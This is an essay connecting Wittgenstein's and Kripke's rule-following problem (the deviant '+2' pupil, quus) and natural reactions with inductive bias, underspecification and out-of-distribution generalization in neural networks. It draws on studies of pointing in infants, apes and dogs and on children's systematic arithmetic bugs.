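# Shared natural reactions and whether neural networks generalize as humans do

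## Why can the same examples be continued in different ways?

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) adopts a common definition of generalization as the transfer of knowledge or skills from specific instances to new contexts. A child who has learned to add small numbers goes on to add large ones, and a program that has learned from labelled photographs goes on to label new ones. In both cases the examples are finite, the possible new cases are far more numerous, and more than one way of continuing fits all the examples. People who learn from the same examples nevertheless tend to continue them in the same way, and philosophers have argued about why since Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Researchers who build neural networks, the programs behind most current artificial intelligence, have met the same problem,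 because a network can handle all its training examples correctly and still treat new inputs in a way nobody intended.

### The pupil who learned to add 2

In section 185 of the *Investigations*, a teacher trains a pupil who can already write out the natural numbers to follow orders of the form "+n". At "+1" the pupil writes 0, 1, 2, 3, and at "+2" the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6. They do exercises and tests with numbers up to 1000. Then the teacher asks for the "+2" series beyond 1000, and the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil doesn't understand, points to the series and replies, "But I went on in the same way." Wittgenstein remarks that it would now be no use to repeat the old examples and explanations.

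Repeating the old examples would not help, because they fit the pupil's way of going on as well as the teacher's. The teacher's rule takes every number n to n + 2. The pupil's rule takes n to n + 2 below 1000, to n + 4 from 1000 up to 2000, to n + 6 from 2000 up to 3000, and so on. The two rules give the same result at all 500 steps from 0 to 1000. A test can reveal the difference only if it includes a number on which the rules differ, and so far none has.

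Longer exercises, running to 2000, would have caught this pupil, but not another who changes step at 2000. The teacher might instead tell the pupil outright to write the next number but one after every number. Wittgenstein replies in section 186 that what follows from that sentence at any given step is exactly what is in question. A pupil who understands "+2" in an odd way can also understand this instruction in an odd way.

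A deviant pupil is a learner who fits every example and then continues in a way the teacher would call wrong. More generally, deviant generalization occurs when any learner, human or machine, agrees with the training examples but departs from the intended rule on new cases. Real pupils make many mistakes, but rarely this one. Wittgenstein attributed this to natural reactions, which are responses people give without reasons or an interpretation, and to the training that builds on them.

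### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke gave the problem its best-known form in a 1982 book, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*. Kripke invented a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Suppose that someone who has never added a number as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the person had always meant quus, so the answer in keeping with past use is 5. Kripke allows that the suggestion is wild, but it is compatible with every sum the person has done. The choice of 57 is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) points out that people are finite and the numbers are not, so for everyone there is some size of number they have never dealt with. In a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke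 writes, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus and not quus. The main question here is instead empirical: why are continuations like 1004 and 5 so rare among people, and would they be rare among machines?

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the quus problem to language models, programs that learn from large bodies of text to predict what comes next. The text a model learned from takes the place of the person's past sums. They argue that a good score on fresh examples does not establish which rule the model has learned, because the fresh examples are only another finite list, and many rules fit the longer list as well. This seems logically right, but it is also true of everyone who has learned to add, and few would conclude that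 people are liable to answer 5. The argument therefore leaves open how often models actually learn the wrong rule, which takes experiments to find out.

### How a neural network learns from examples

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the colour values of the pixels in a photograph. The network multiplies these numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple operation to each sum and passes the new numbers to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer outputs numbers, such as a score for each of ten kinds of object. Each setting of the weights gives one function from inputs to outputs, and learning means finding a good setting (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*).

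Training usually starts from random weights. In the simplest case the engineers supply examples, each an input paired with the desired output, together with an error measure called the loss: a single number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the desired ones. The training program takes a small batch of examples, works out which way each weight would have to move to lower the loss, shifts every weight a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, write one such step as

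new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L for the slope of the loss on that batch, and η for the size of the step. The method is stochastic gradient descent, and almost all current training methods are variants of it. When the loss is low enough the engineers stop, fix the weights, and apply the resulting function to new inputs.

The loss depends only on the training examples. CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset, has 60,000 pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. With three colour values per pixel and 256 possible levels for each, the number of possible pictures of that size has about 7,400 digits. Nearly all of them would look like static to a person, but the network returns an answer for every one. Any setting of the weights that is perfect on the training pictures also fixes the answers everywhere else, and another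 perfect setting may fix them differently, a problem called underspecification. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) stresses that two networks can do equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways and therefore generalize differently. It concludes that standard testing alone cannot ensure that a widely used system is safe.

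In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss at length, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels on a standard set of pictures with random ones, so that there was no pattern to learn. Popular networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did well on new pictures. Their design evidently let them represent a great many useless functions, including ones that fit the data, but training on the true labels still arrived at useful ones.

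### Three points and many curves

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one continuation over others that fit its examples equally well. Some biases are restrictions, which exclude certain functions from the start, and others are preferences, which rank the functions that remain.

A small case shows how much work this does. Take the series 2, 4, 6 and write it as three points: the value is 2 at x = 1, 4 at x = 2, and 6 at x = 3. The straight line y = 2x passes through all three and continues the series with 8, 10, 12. But so far as the three points go, one could equally well use any curve of the form

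y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

with any number at all for c, because the added product is zero at x = 1, 2 and 3. At x = 4 the product is 6, so the fourth value is 8 + 6c. With c = 1 the series runs 2, 4, 6, 14, 34. With a suitable c the fourth number can be anything one likes.

Except when c is zero, these curves are cubics. A cubic has four coefficients (for the constant, x, x² and x³), and three points are not enough to determine them. Suppose the learner is plain gradient descent, starting with all four at zero. Lavie and colleagues note that, for problems of this type, this method ends at the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest sum of squares. Multiplying out the formula above gives that sum as 194c² + 44c + 4, which is smallest when c is about −0.113. So this learner continues 2, 4, 6 with roughly 7.3, 7.3 and 5.2, even though it fits the three examples exactly and nobody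 designed it to continue them unusually.

We can keep the same examples and the same family of curves but add to the loss a penalty for using x² or x³, with no penalty for the constant or x. The learner then predicts 8, 10, 12, because the line is the only exact fit without a penalty.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends learners broadly of this second kind, which combine a very flexible family of functions with a penalty that grows with the power of x. Such a learner uses high powers only when the data require them. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias because it doesn't exclude any function in the family. A learner that could draw only straight lines would also have answered 8, but it couldn't fit the series if the true pattern were curved.

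The preference may also come from a seemingly minor choice, such as how a model's terms are scaled. Lavie and colleagues fitted polynomials to data and varied the scaling of the terms, which alters which curves count as having small coefficients. The scaling made no difference to the result when there were fewer coefficients than data points. When there were more, it changed the error on new points, though a fairly wide range of scalings worked well. The networks in Zhang's experiment resemble the second case because they have far more weights than training pictures.

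With a strong enough inductive bias, a single example can determine a whole function. In *Filter Equivariant Functions*, Lewis, Ghani and colleagues (2025) consider a learner who knows only that reversing the list [2, 3] gives [3, 2]. Asked to reverse [2, 4, 3], most people would say [3, 4, 2], but the example also allows the quus-like answer [2, 4, 3], which leaves the longer list unchanged. Lewis and colleagues then impose two conditions. Swapping the items for other items must have the same effect before or after applying the function, and so must deleting items. Deleting the 4 first leaves [2, 3], which the function turns into [3, 2]. Deleting the 4 from the quus-like answer leaves [2, 3] instead, so the conditions exclude that answer. Deleting the 2 or the 3 fixes the order of the other pairs, and only [3, 4, 2] meets both conditions. The same reasoning determines the answer for lists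 of every length. However, the conditions did not come from the example, and Lewis and colleagues concede that a sceptic could question them just as Kripke's sceptic questions "plus".

People have inductive biases too. Ilievski and colleagues attribute the human ability to learn from a few examples largely to strong common-sense expectations about the physical world and other people's behaviour, which come from evolution, experience or both. A bias towards simple rules is one that people and networks might share.

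### Inputs unlike the training examples

An engineer can get a fair estimate of how often a trained network will err on new inputs by testing it on examples held back from training. This assumes that the new inputs come from the same source as the training examples, independently and with the same probabilities.

Inputs unlike those a system trained on are out of distribution. Ilievski and colleagues say that no guarantees are available for such inputs in the general case. Numbers beyond 1000 are out of distribution for Wittgenstein's pupil, 68 + 57 is for the person who has added only smaller numbers, and x = 4 is for the learner with three points. The deviant pupil would get full marks on a test that used held-back numbers below 1000.

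Researchers have not agreed on how different test data must be from training data to count as out of distribution. Barman and colleagues warn that some tests that researchers call out of distribution may lie close to the training data. A good score on such a test shows that the network tolerates a small change, but a larger change could still reveal that it follows a different rule.

### Agreeing and being right

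To compare how people and networks generalize, one has to look at inputs whose answers their shared examples don't determine. Any two learners who have mastered the examples will agree on them, so this agreement doesn't show how either will respond to new inputs.

On the open inputs there are two things to check: whether the learners agree with each other, and whether their answers are correct by the rule the teacher intended. Two pupils who both write 1004 after 1000 agree perfectly and are both wrong. A calculator and a tired clerk may disagree about a long sum because the calculator is right. For the same reason a network could be more accurate than people overall and yet, where it does fail, fail in ways no person would; and a network that shared every human reaction would share the human errors too. (Whether "correct" means anything beyond what trained people agree on is a dispute among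 philosophers, and Kripke's sceptic is at the centre of it.)

A person and a network shown the same examples may also differ in what they learned beforehand. A person who sees three pictures of an unfamiliar animal has spent years looking at other animals, while a network has learned from whatever its training set contained. If the two then sort a fourth picture differently, the cause may be a difference in inductive bias or only a difference in the examples they learned from earlier. An experimenter can control every input a small network has ever received, but cannot do the same for an adult.

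## What are natural reactions, and what do they explain?

Two learners may differ in what they learned earlier, and also in how they respond before anyone has taught them anything. On Wittgenstein's account, every lesson depends on these untaught responses, or natural reactions. He develops the idea mostly through short scenes of teaching, first in the *Brown Book*, which he dictated in English in 1934 and 1935, and later in the *Investigations*.

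### What a lesson takes for granted

In section 143, the pupil who later goes wrong at 1000 is learning to write the numerals from 0 to 9. The teacher writes them out and the pupil copies them, at first perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand. Then the pupil has to go on alone, and Wittgenstein imagines how this could fail. The pupil might write the digits in no order at all, and communication stops there. Or he might make a systematic mistake and write 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. The teacher could try to break him of it like a bad habit, or could accept his order and teach the usual one as a variation on it, but either approach might not work.

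Suppose the pupil gets the ten digits right. The teacher then shows how they recur in the units and then in the tens, by underlining figures or writing them one under another. At some point the pupil either continues by himself or doesn't. Wittgenstein comments in section 145 that "the effect of any further explanation depends on his reaction". Underlining helps only a pupil who looks at the underlined figure and expects it to matter in the next row too. To explain what underlining is for, the teacher would need some other gesture, and the pupil would have to respond to that one.

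In section 185, Wittgenstein compares the pupil who writes 1004 with someone who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist. This person sees the whole hand, and nothing in its shape rules out the direction he takes. Most people look from wrist to fingertip and would struggle to say why. In the *Brown Book* version, the man follows the arm back towards the shoulder, and Wittgenstein adds that "understanding here means the same as reacting".

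The *Brown Book* has several more cases of this kind. Someone teaching a dog to retrieve encourages it with gestures and sounds, most of which a cat wouldn't respond to. In an imaginary tribe, children learn the numerals up to 20 and practise counting beads. When a child reaches 20, the adult makes a gesture that suggests going on, and the child usually says "21". The tribe separates a child who doesn't respond from the others and treats it as a lunatic. In a third case, an adult takes away a child's ball, stick and rattle and begins to list them. After "a ball, a stick", the adult breaks off with an expectant face and a raised voice, and the exercise depends on the child adding the rattle.

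Wittgenstein calls it a misunderstanding to think that the child with the toys silently works out what the adult wants, since a child who could ask itself "Does he want me to continue, or to repeat what he said?" would already have a language. *Bring Me an Apple!* (Valeri, 2025) connects this point with the opening of the *Investigations*, where Wittgenstein quotes St Augustine's memory of learning to speak. Augustine describes his infant self as watching the adults, drawing inferences and testing them, like a traveller who already has one language and needs another. Wittgenstein calls early teaching *Abrichtung*, a German word ordinarily used for training animals. Explanation comes later, once training has equipped learners to ask questions.

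### From a response to a rule

Section 244, on the word "pain", gives the shortest complete example of how a natural reaction becomes part of language. A child hurts himself and cries, which nobody taught him to do. Adults talk to him and teach him exclamations, and later sentences, which he comes to use where he would once only have cried. If children never cried or winced, adults would not know when to teach them the word. The adults have natural reactions too. In *Zettel*, a posthumous collection of remarks, Wittgenstein calls it a primitive reaction to tend the part that hurts when someone else is in pain. Wee (2024), in *Action and Necessity*, holds that such reactions are what make it possible to learn any rule of language.

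In the training that section 208 describes, the teacher does something, the pupil does it after him, and the teacher influences the pupil by showing agreement, rejection, expectation or encouragement. This too assumes that a frown will discourage the pupil and a nod will encourage him. Wittgenstein insists that in teaching this way he communicates no less than he knows himself, so the pupil does not have to guess at a fuller explanation that the teacher is withholding.

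Following a rule takes more than a trained response. In section 198, Wittgenstein considers a person who has been trained to react to a sign-post in a particular way. He grants that the training explains how the person came to go by the sign-post, but he adds that a person can go by a sign-post only because there is a regular use of sign-posts, a custom. For the same reason, he denies that a rule could have been followed only once, by only one person. In section 202 he adds that thinking one is obeying a rule is different from obeying it, a distinction that would be hard to maintain if each person's impression were the only standard.

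The last condition is agreement. Section 207 describes people who go about ordinary human activities while making sounds that seem like speech. If one of them is gagged, their work falls into confusion, yet there is no regular connection between the sounds and what they do. Wittgenstein says there is "not enough regularity" to call it language. Similarly, he writes in section 142 that weighing cheese to set its price would lose its point if lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. Section 242 applies this to people, holding that what we call measuring depends partly on their getting fairly constant results. If ten people with the same ruler regularly got ten unrelated lengths for one table, they would have no practice of measuring, so their different results would not be a disagreement about its length.

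Section 241 raises the objection that this seems to make truth a matter of voting. Wittgenstein answers that people agree in the language they use, and that this is agreement "not ... in opinions but in form of life". A form of life is, roughly, the shared activities, responses and training within which words and rules have their use. *Elucidating Forms of Life* (Boncompagni, 2015) quotes an earlier, more explicit version from a 1938 notebook, where Wittgenstein asks how it is that we all apply a rule in the same way and answers, "By training, discipline, and the forms of our life". In lectures the next year, which Wee quotes, he spoke of a consensus of action, in which people react in the same way.

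The account is meant to explain how a few examples can be enough to teach someone a rule, and to describe what has to be in place before anything counts as a rule. The explanation is a claim about what learners do, but no experiment bears directly on the description. Wittgenstein cared mainly about the description. He says in section 144 that he is offering a picture that might change how we look at a case, not reporting experience of pupils who could learn no more. Valeri warns against reading his remarks as a theory of the causes of human customs, though she notes he allowed that conceptual work might give scientific research a new direction.

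An appeal to natural reactions can easily be empty as a causal explanation. If the only evidence that pupils share a reaction to "+2" is that they all write 1002 after 1000, then "shared reaction" is just another name for the agreement it was supposed to explain. The explanation has more content when the reaction appears before pupils learn the rule and helps to teach more than one thing. For example, children look where a finger points before they can count, and teachers rely on this to teach colours, names and sums.

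### Why another interpretation cannot take its place

Even a clear instruction may not replace a natural reaction, because people can follow the instruction in different ways. The *Brown Book* gives an example. A man moves about according to a table that pairs four letters with arrows: a with right, b with left, c with up and d with down. Given the order "aacaddd", he reads straight across the table and goes right, right, up, right, and then down three times. But suppose he instead takes each letter with the arrow one row below it, and the last letter with the arrow at the top. With the same table and order, he now goes left, left, down, left, and then right three times.

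We could add a diagram showing that the lines run straight across. But he might take that oddly too, as the pupil might with a rewording of "+2", and then need a diagram for reading the diagram, and so on. If the instructions never end, he never moves. If they do end, he has no instruction for how to take the last one, and simply acts on it in one way or another. Adding more instructions only changes which one is last.

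This is the argument behind the paradox of section 201, that no rule could determine a course of action because any action can be made to accord with it. Wittgenstein says the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. We offer one interpretation after another, as if each would satisfy us until we thought of the next, and so overlook that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*". This way of grasping a rule shows in what people do when they follow or break it. He recommends using "interpretation" only for replacing one expression of a rule with another.

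An inner feeling for the right step doesn't solve the problem either. In section 213, Wittgenstein asks how we would know how to obey an inner voice, since any voice that can guide us right can also mislead us. Philip Pettit argues more generally in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following* that we can define some of the properties we judge things by, but because definitions use other words, we must pick out some properties without a definition to avoid an infinite regress.

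A person's reasons for the next step soon run out. In section 217, Wittgenstein describes a digger who reaches bedrock, whose spade is turned, and who is then inclined to say, "This is simply what I do." In section 219 he writes, "I obey the rule *blindly*," meaning that the person does not first survey several possible continuations and choose among them. Someone who writes 1002 after 1000 in this way is not being careless, and can still check the sum or correct a slip.

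Pettit thinks that a bare disposition to respond is not enough, since following a rule involves trying to get something right. He compares habit to cattle that wander along with a cowboy behind them, ready to turn back any that stray. Habit may lead me to take a pepper for a tomato, but when I bite into it I notice and think again. He starts with creatures that become sensitive to a pattern much as animals do under conditioning, then supposes that they also act together and teach one another. When two of them sort the same thing differently, they can recognize that at least one of them is wrong. This seems a fair addition to the account, but it still needs the first response, because thinking again about the pepper also has to end somewhere.

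Some of these reactions appear only after people have learned language. Wee points out that people who already speak can use a word in a new context without a rule for doing so, and that others usually understand them. We talk of feeding a parking meter and understand it at once. Yet leaving a bushel of carrots in front of a lion hardly counts as feeding it, though nobody learned a rule that excludes the carrots. These later reactions depend on years of training, so it is hard to say where the natural part of the account ends.

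### Readings of "form of life"

That difficulty recurs in a long dispute about what a form of life is. The phrase occurs only five times in the *Investigations*, and Wittgenstein never defines it. Readers have disagreed over whether it refers to something biological or cultural, whether human beings have one form of life or many, and whether we can learn about it by observation.

In 1968, J. F. M. Hunter interpreted Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life" as a biological characteristic of human beings. The phrase's origin counts against a purely biological reading. Boncompagni found that it first appears in Wittgenstein's writings in a 1936 German revision of the *Brown Book*, in a passage about a people with one word for both red and green, where the English text has "culture". Stanley Cavell saw two dimensions in the concept, a vertical one that separates human life from that of other animals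 and a horizontal one along which human societies differ.

Newton Garver argued that there is a single human form of life, and that the only others are those of animals and of Wittgenstein's imaginary tribes. Max Black counted many, because he tied forms of life to particular activities, each with its own part of language. The third disagreement is about whether forms of life can be observed and described. Some readers think they can, as an anthropologist observes customs. Jonathan Lear and others think a form of life is what makes it possible to describe or mean anything at all, and so isn't one more item to describe. This gives it a role like the one Immanuel Kant gave to the mind's own contribution to experience.

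Boncompagni shows that these answers can be combined in different ways. Hunter thinks there is one form of life and that it can be observed, whereas Bernard Williams combines the Kantian reading with the possibility of several. Boncompagni also finds that Wittgenstein's own view drifted from many observable cultures in the 1930s towards a single human way of living. Her later book, *Wittgenstein on Forms of Life* (2022), treats the phrase "form of life" as a methodological tool for directing attention to the wider life around our words, rather than as a name for any particular thing.

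Meredith Williams, in *The Human Form of Life* (2024), objects that a phrase can't direct attention anywhere unless it means something. She argues for one human form of life in which the animal and the cultural are inseparable. A metre stick, for example, is a cultural standard, but it has to be stiff enough to keep its length, and using it requires hands that can grip and eyes that can guide them. Another of her examples is a child learning the word "ball". The adult and child look at the ball and at each other, the adult says the word, and the child repeats it. Williams says the child can't yet distinguish the ball from its label, and so learns what the thing *is*.

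Williams seems right that the phrase must mean something, and her examples show why it is so hard to separate the biological from the cultural in a human learner. But explaining why pupils go on in the same way doesn't depend on separating them. Section 185 appeals only to what comes naturally to a person, and one can ask how widely people share a response before settling whether it came from their genes or their upbringing.

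### How fragile is the agreement?

Cavell drew a less comfortable conclusion from the same passages. In a 1962 essay on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, he observed that we learn words in certain contexts and are then expected, and expect others, to use them in new ones. Nothing guarantees that we will all do this in the same way. We mostly do, and this is a matter of sharing interests, feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is similar to what. He wrote that human speech and community rest on "nothing more, but nothing less, than this", and he called this vision terrifying.

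Wee quotes a passage in which Cavell imagines someone bored by an earthquake, or angry at a pin or a cloud. People generally don't respond in these ways, though no rule of language forbids it. If they did, "boredom" and "anger" would be different concepts. Baz (2018), in *Stanley Cavell's Argument of the Ordinary*, draws the lesson that anything we say, including philosophy, depends on a common background and is vulnerable because of it.

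Cavell also emphasized that in section 217 the teacher with the turned spade is only *inclined* to say "This is simply what I do". He might say it and give up on the pupil, or he might say nothing and try again tomorrow. The tribe that treats an unresponsive child as a lunatic has chosen to give up. A community therefore has some choice in how it treats deviant pupils, and the agreement lasts in part because teachers are patient.

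When Cavell calls human agreement fragile, he means that nothing deeper supports it. Such agreement could still be stable, and we have to look at what people do to find out how often it breaks.

### Who follows a pointing finger?

Experiments have found that dogs do not look only at the finger when a person points at something, though many people believe they do. Valeri's epigraph, a line by the novelist David Foster Wallace, repeats this belief. In the usual test, a person hides food or a toy in one of two containers and points to the right one. The subject then chooses a container, and would be right half the time by guessing.

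Human infants don't follow pointing from birth. Murphy and Messer, in *Mothers, Infants and Pointing* (1977), found that nine-month-olds followed their mothers' pointing mainly when the object lay close to the line between hand and eye, while fourteen-month-olds managed harder cases. Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005), in *One-Year-Olds Comprehend the Communicative Intentions Behind Gestures in a Hiding Game*, gave the container test to children of 14, 18 and 24 months, and all three age groups used the point to find the toy. In a control condition, the adult held out a finger in much the same way but absent-mindedly, without addressing the child, and the children no longer used it as a guide. So even at fourteen months, the reaction is more selective than a reflex to look along any extended finger.

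The response also seems to be common across societies. In *A Prelinguistic Gestural Universal of Human Communication*, Liszkowski, Brown and colleagues (2012) observed infants and their caregivers in seven cultures. Both infants and caregivers pointed in all seven, and the infants started at similar ages.

Chimpanzees, at least in captivity, are worse than young children at following a pointing finger. Povinelli and colleagues reported in 1997 that adolescent chimpanzees tended to choose whichever box was nearer to the experimenter's hand, even when the finger pointed at the other one, while young children followed the direction of the finger. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tests about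 objects, such as tracking a hidden reward. On the social tests, some of which required following a point or a look, the children were right about 74 per cent of the time and the apes about half as often.

Dogs are much more distant relatives of ours, yet they respond more as children do. In a 2021 study, *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Domestic Dogs*, Salomons and colleagues found that 17 of 31 dog puppies reliably went to the bowl that a person indicated. None of the 26 wolf puppies did, although they had spent more time with people. The same year, Bray and colleagues tested 375 eight-week-old retriever puppies and found that they followed points from the first trials, before they could have learned the game. Relatedness accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation among the puppies.

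These results fit the *Brown Book*'s dog and cat well. The same gesture, made by the same person, works on one animal and not on another, and the dogs' success on the first trials shows that the response needn't come from training in the task. But upbringing matters more than a simple ranking of species suggests. Udell, Dorey and Wynne reported in 2008 that wolves used to people could follow points at least as well as pet dogs, while dogs in a shelter did poorly. Lyn, Russell and Hopkins found in 2010 that apes raised in close, language-rich contact with people understood pointing better than apes raised in the standard way. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins have since argued that most comparisons set home-reared children against institutionalized apes, so that species and upbringing vary together. Their objection weakens the claim that apes lack the capacity, but it doesn't affect Wittgenstein's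 point, which requires only that the response, whatever its origin, be in place when the lesson begins.

The chimpanzees that failed preferred the box near the hand, and younger infants follow the finger only part of the way. Neither error is the reversed response in Wittgenstein's example, in which a learner consistently looks from fingertip to wrist and on past the elbow.

### Pupils who really do go on differently

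Arithmetic lessons are a harder test, because they come after years of common training and every answer is written down. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton (1978) examined some 20,000 test answers from about 1,300 schoolchildren. They wrote ordinary subtraction as a computer program, changed or removed individual steps, and looked for altered versions that gave the same answers as a given child, including the mistakes. They called the alterations bugs.

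Many children consistently followed a wrong procedure. Two of the most common bugs each accounted for the work of more than fifty pupils. In one, the pupil always subtracts the smaller digit in a column from the larger, whichever is on top, so 253 − 118 comes to 145 instead of 135. In the other, the pupil who has to borrow from a zero changes it to 9 but forgets to take anything from the next column, so 103 − 45 comes to 158 instead of 58. This second pupil gets every other subtraction right, so if his lessons so far contained no problems that require borrowing from a zero, he is a real example of the deviant pupil.

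Brown and Burton's best example concerns addition. A pupil gives these answers:

41 + 9 = 50

328 + 917 = 1345

989 + 52 = 1141

66 + 887 = 1053

The first is correct, and each of the others is too large by 100. The pupil carries properly but never clears the carry, so a 1 carried into the tens gets added again in the hundreds. Brown and Burton suggest that a child might do this because he keeps track of carries on his fingers and forgets to fold them down again. No sum of two-digit numbers can reveal the mistake, because the tens are the last column and the leftover 1 is never added.

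So real pupils do continue their examples in deviant ways, and not very rarely. People's reactions to a lesson in subtraction are clearly less uniform than their reactions to a pointing finger. But the deviations are far from arbitrary. The common bugs appear where the procedure gets difficult, at a zero or a second carry, and once someone has described a bug, it is easy to see how a child might make that mistake. Addition, by contrast, gets no harder at 57, nor does adding 2 at 1000.

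The wrong procedures are also not always stable. Kurt VanLehn, who continued this research, reported in *Bugs Are Not Enough* (1982) that many children switched from one bug to another between tests, or even within a test. He and Brown explained this by supposing that a child who reaches a step he can't perform improvises a way past it, and may improvise differently next time. Wittgenstein's remark that no sharp line divides random from systematic mistakes describes these children rather well. They are also easier to teach than the pupil of section 185, who sees nothing wrong at 1004, because a child who is improvising has at least noticed that he is stuck.

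## Does sharing reactions make a continuation correct, or only common?

A pupil who writes 253 − 118 = 145 is wrong, even if the whole class agrees on 145 because they all learned the same faulty method. It is harder to say that a whole community is wrong, because there is no outside authority to check its answers against.

One can accept that people who learn from the same examples agree because they share natural reactions, and still reject the claim that correctness consists in this agreement. The first claim is causal, and evidence such as the experiments on pointing bears on it. The second is constitutive, and it implies that 1002 is the right number to write after 1000 *because* nearly everyone trained in "+2" writes it.

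Wittgenstein seems to have wanted neither to claim that shared reactions make a continuation correct nor simply to deny it. Late in the *Investigations* he insists that "twice two is four" doesn't mean the same as "human beings believe that twice two is four". But he is also suspicious of the claim that twice two would still be four even if everybody believed it was five. He asks what it would be like for everybody to believe that, and can only imagine people with a different calculus, or with a technique that we wouldn't call calculating.

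### What people will say and what they should say

Kripke's sceptic grants the person who answers 125 a perfect memory of everything they have done and thought. As Alexander Miller emphasizes in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning* (2024), Kripke thinks that even an omniscient God would find nothing in that history that settled whether the person had meant plus or quus. More evidence wouldn't help, because there seems to be no fact about which one they meant.

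Appealing to a simpler rule doesn't help either. The person might say that to add x and y they count out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" the person may have meant "quount", which gives the usual result unless one of the two heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case it gives 5.

If natural reactions explain why people agree, the obvious candidate for the missing fact is a disposition, a settled tendency to respond in a certain way. On this proposal, to mean plus is just to be disposed to answer with the sum.

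Kripke raises two difficulties for the proposal that a person's dispositions determine which function they mean. First, nobody is disposed to add numbers too long to read in a lifetime, so a person's dispositions also fit a version of quus that differs from addition only for such numbers. Simon Blackburn answered that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, though no glass would last the journey. Paul Boghossian objected, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that it would still be the same sort of glass there, whereas a person who could add such numbers might need a brain the size of the universe. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, the proposal implies that they mean a function other than addition, for which 28 is the right answer.

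Kripke thought a further objection was more fundamental. Even if a person's dispositions covered every sum and contained no errors, they would show only that the person *will* say 125, while what the person means by "plus" is supposed to determine that they *should* say it. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), Hannah Ginsborg gives the example of a pinch of salt. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water, but when it doesn't dissolve because the solution is saturated, we don't say it has made a mistake. A person who forgets to carry and says 115 has made one, and a defender of the dispositional theory has to explain the difference.

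Some philosophers, including Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss, deny that meaning involves any "should" of this kind. On their view, to call a use of "green" correct is only to say that the thing is green, and whether one ought to speak correctly is a separate question. If they are right, the deepest objection fails, but the two about the right function remain.

"Nearly everyone will say 125" is a prediction, just as "she will say 125" is, and neither makes 125 the correct answer. Kripke warned that a theory identifying the right answer with the one the community is disposed to give would face some of the same criticisms as a theory about one person. This counts heavily against the constitutive claim, at least in its simplest form.

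### Kripke's sceptical solution

In the solution he offers on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke concedes that no fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus. He then asks when people are entitled to say that someone means plus, and how saying so is useful to them.

We may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially on easy sums, and if his mistakes look like slips in a procedure we recognize. For 68 + 57, an answer of 115 would pass as such a slip, but 5 would not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* shows why such judgments are useful by repeating Kripke's example of a grocer who reads a slip marked "five red apples" and hands over one apple for each numeral he recites. The customer needs the grocer to count as other people do, and saying that he means five by "five" marks him as someone customers can rely on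 to do so.

None of this works for a person considered in isolation. Someone alone since birth on an island may feel sure that "green" applies to the next object, but nobody else is there to respond differently. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so Kripke concludes that we can't speak of him as following a rule.

Kripke treats people's agreement as a brute fact about their form of life. He allows that there might be beings who all gave quus-like answers. Their shared form of life would be bizarre and incomprehensible to us, but they could ascribe rules to one another just as we do. Their teachers would accept a child's answer of 5 and correct an answer of 125.

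Kripke's solution covers when we may *say* that someone follows a rule, and leaves open what makes an answer right. So it doesn't imply that 125 is correct for us and 5 is correct for them just because most members of each group say so. It also concerns the word "plus" and not the numbers. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, 125 is the sum of 68 and 57 whatever anybody means by "plus". Beings who answered 5 would be using the word to ask for something else, and would not have discovered a different sum.

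Kripke's solution still has a weakness, which Boghossian, Hattiangadi and others have raised in different forms. "Say that Jones means addition only if his answers agree with yours" is itself an instruction, and people have followed it only a finite number of times. A sceptic could suggest that by "agree" we have always meant something that will differ from agreement starting tomorrow. If there is no fact about what we meant, it is unclear how anyone could apply Kripke's conditions correctly or incorrectly. Kripke could reply that people do in fact judge agreement in the same way, just as they add in the same way. This is surely true, but it only repeats the causal claim.

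### McDowell on bedrock

John McDowell thinks Kripke was wrong to accept the paradox. His 1984 essay *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule* relies on section 201, where Wittgenstein rejects the idea that grasping a rule always requires interpreting it. Once we drop that idea, there is no gap between the rule and its application for the community's agreement to fill.

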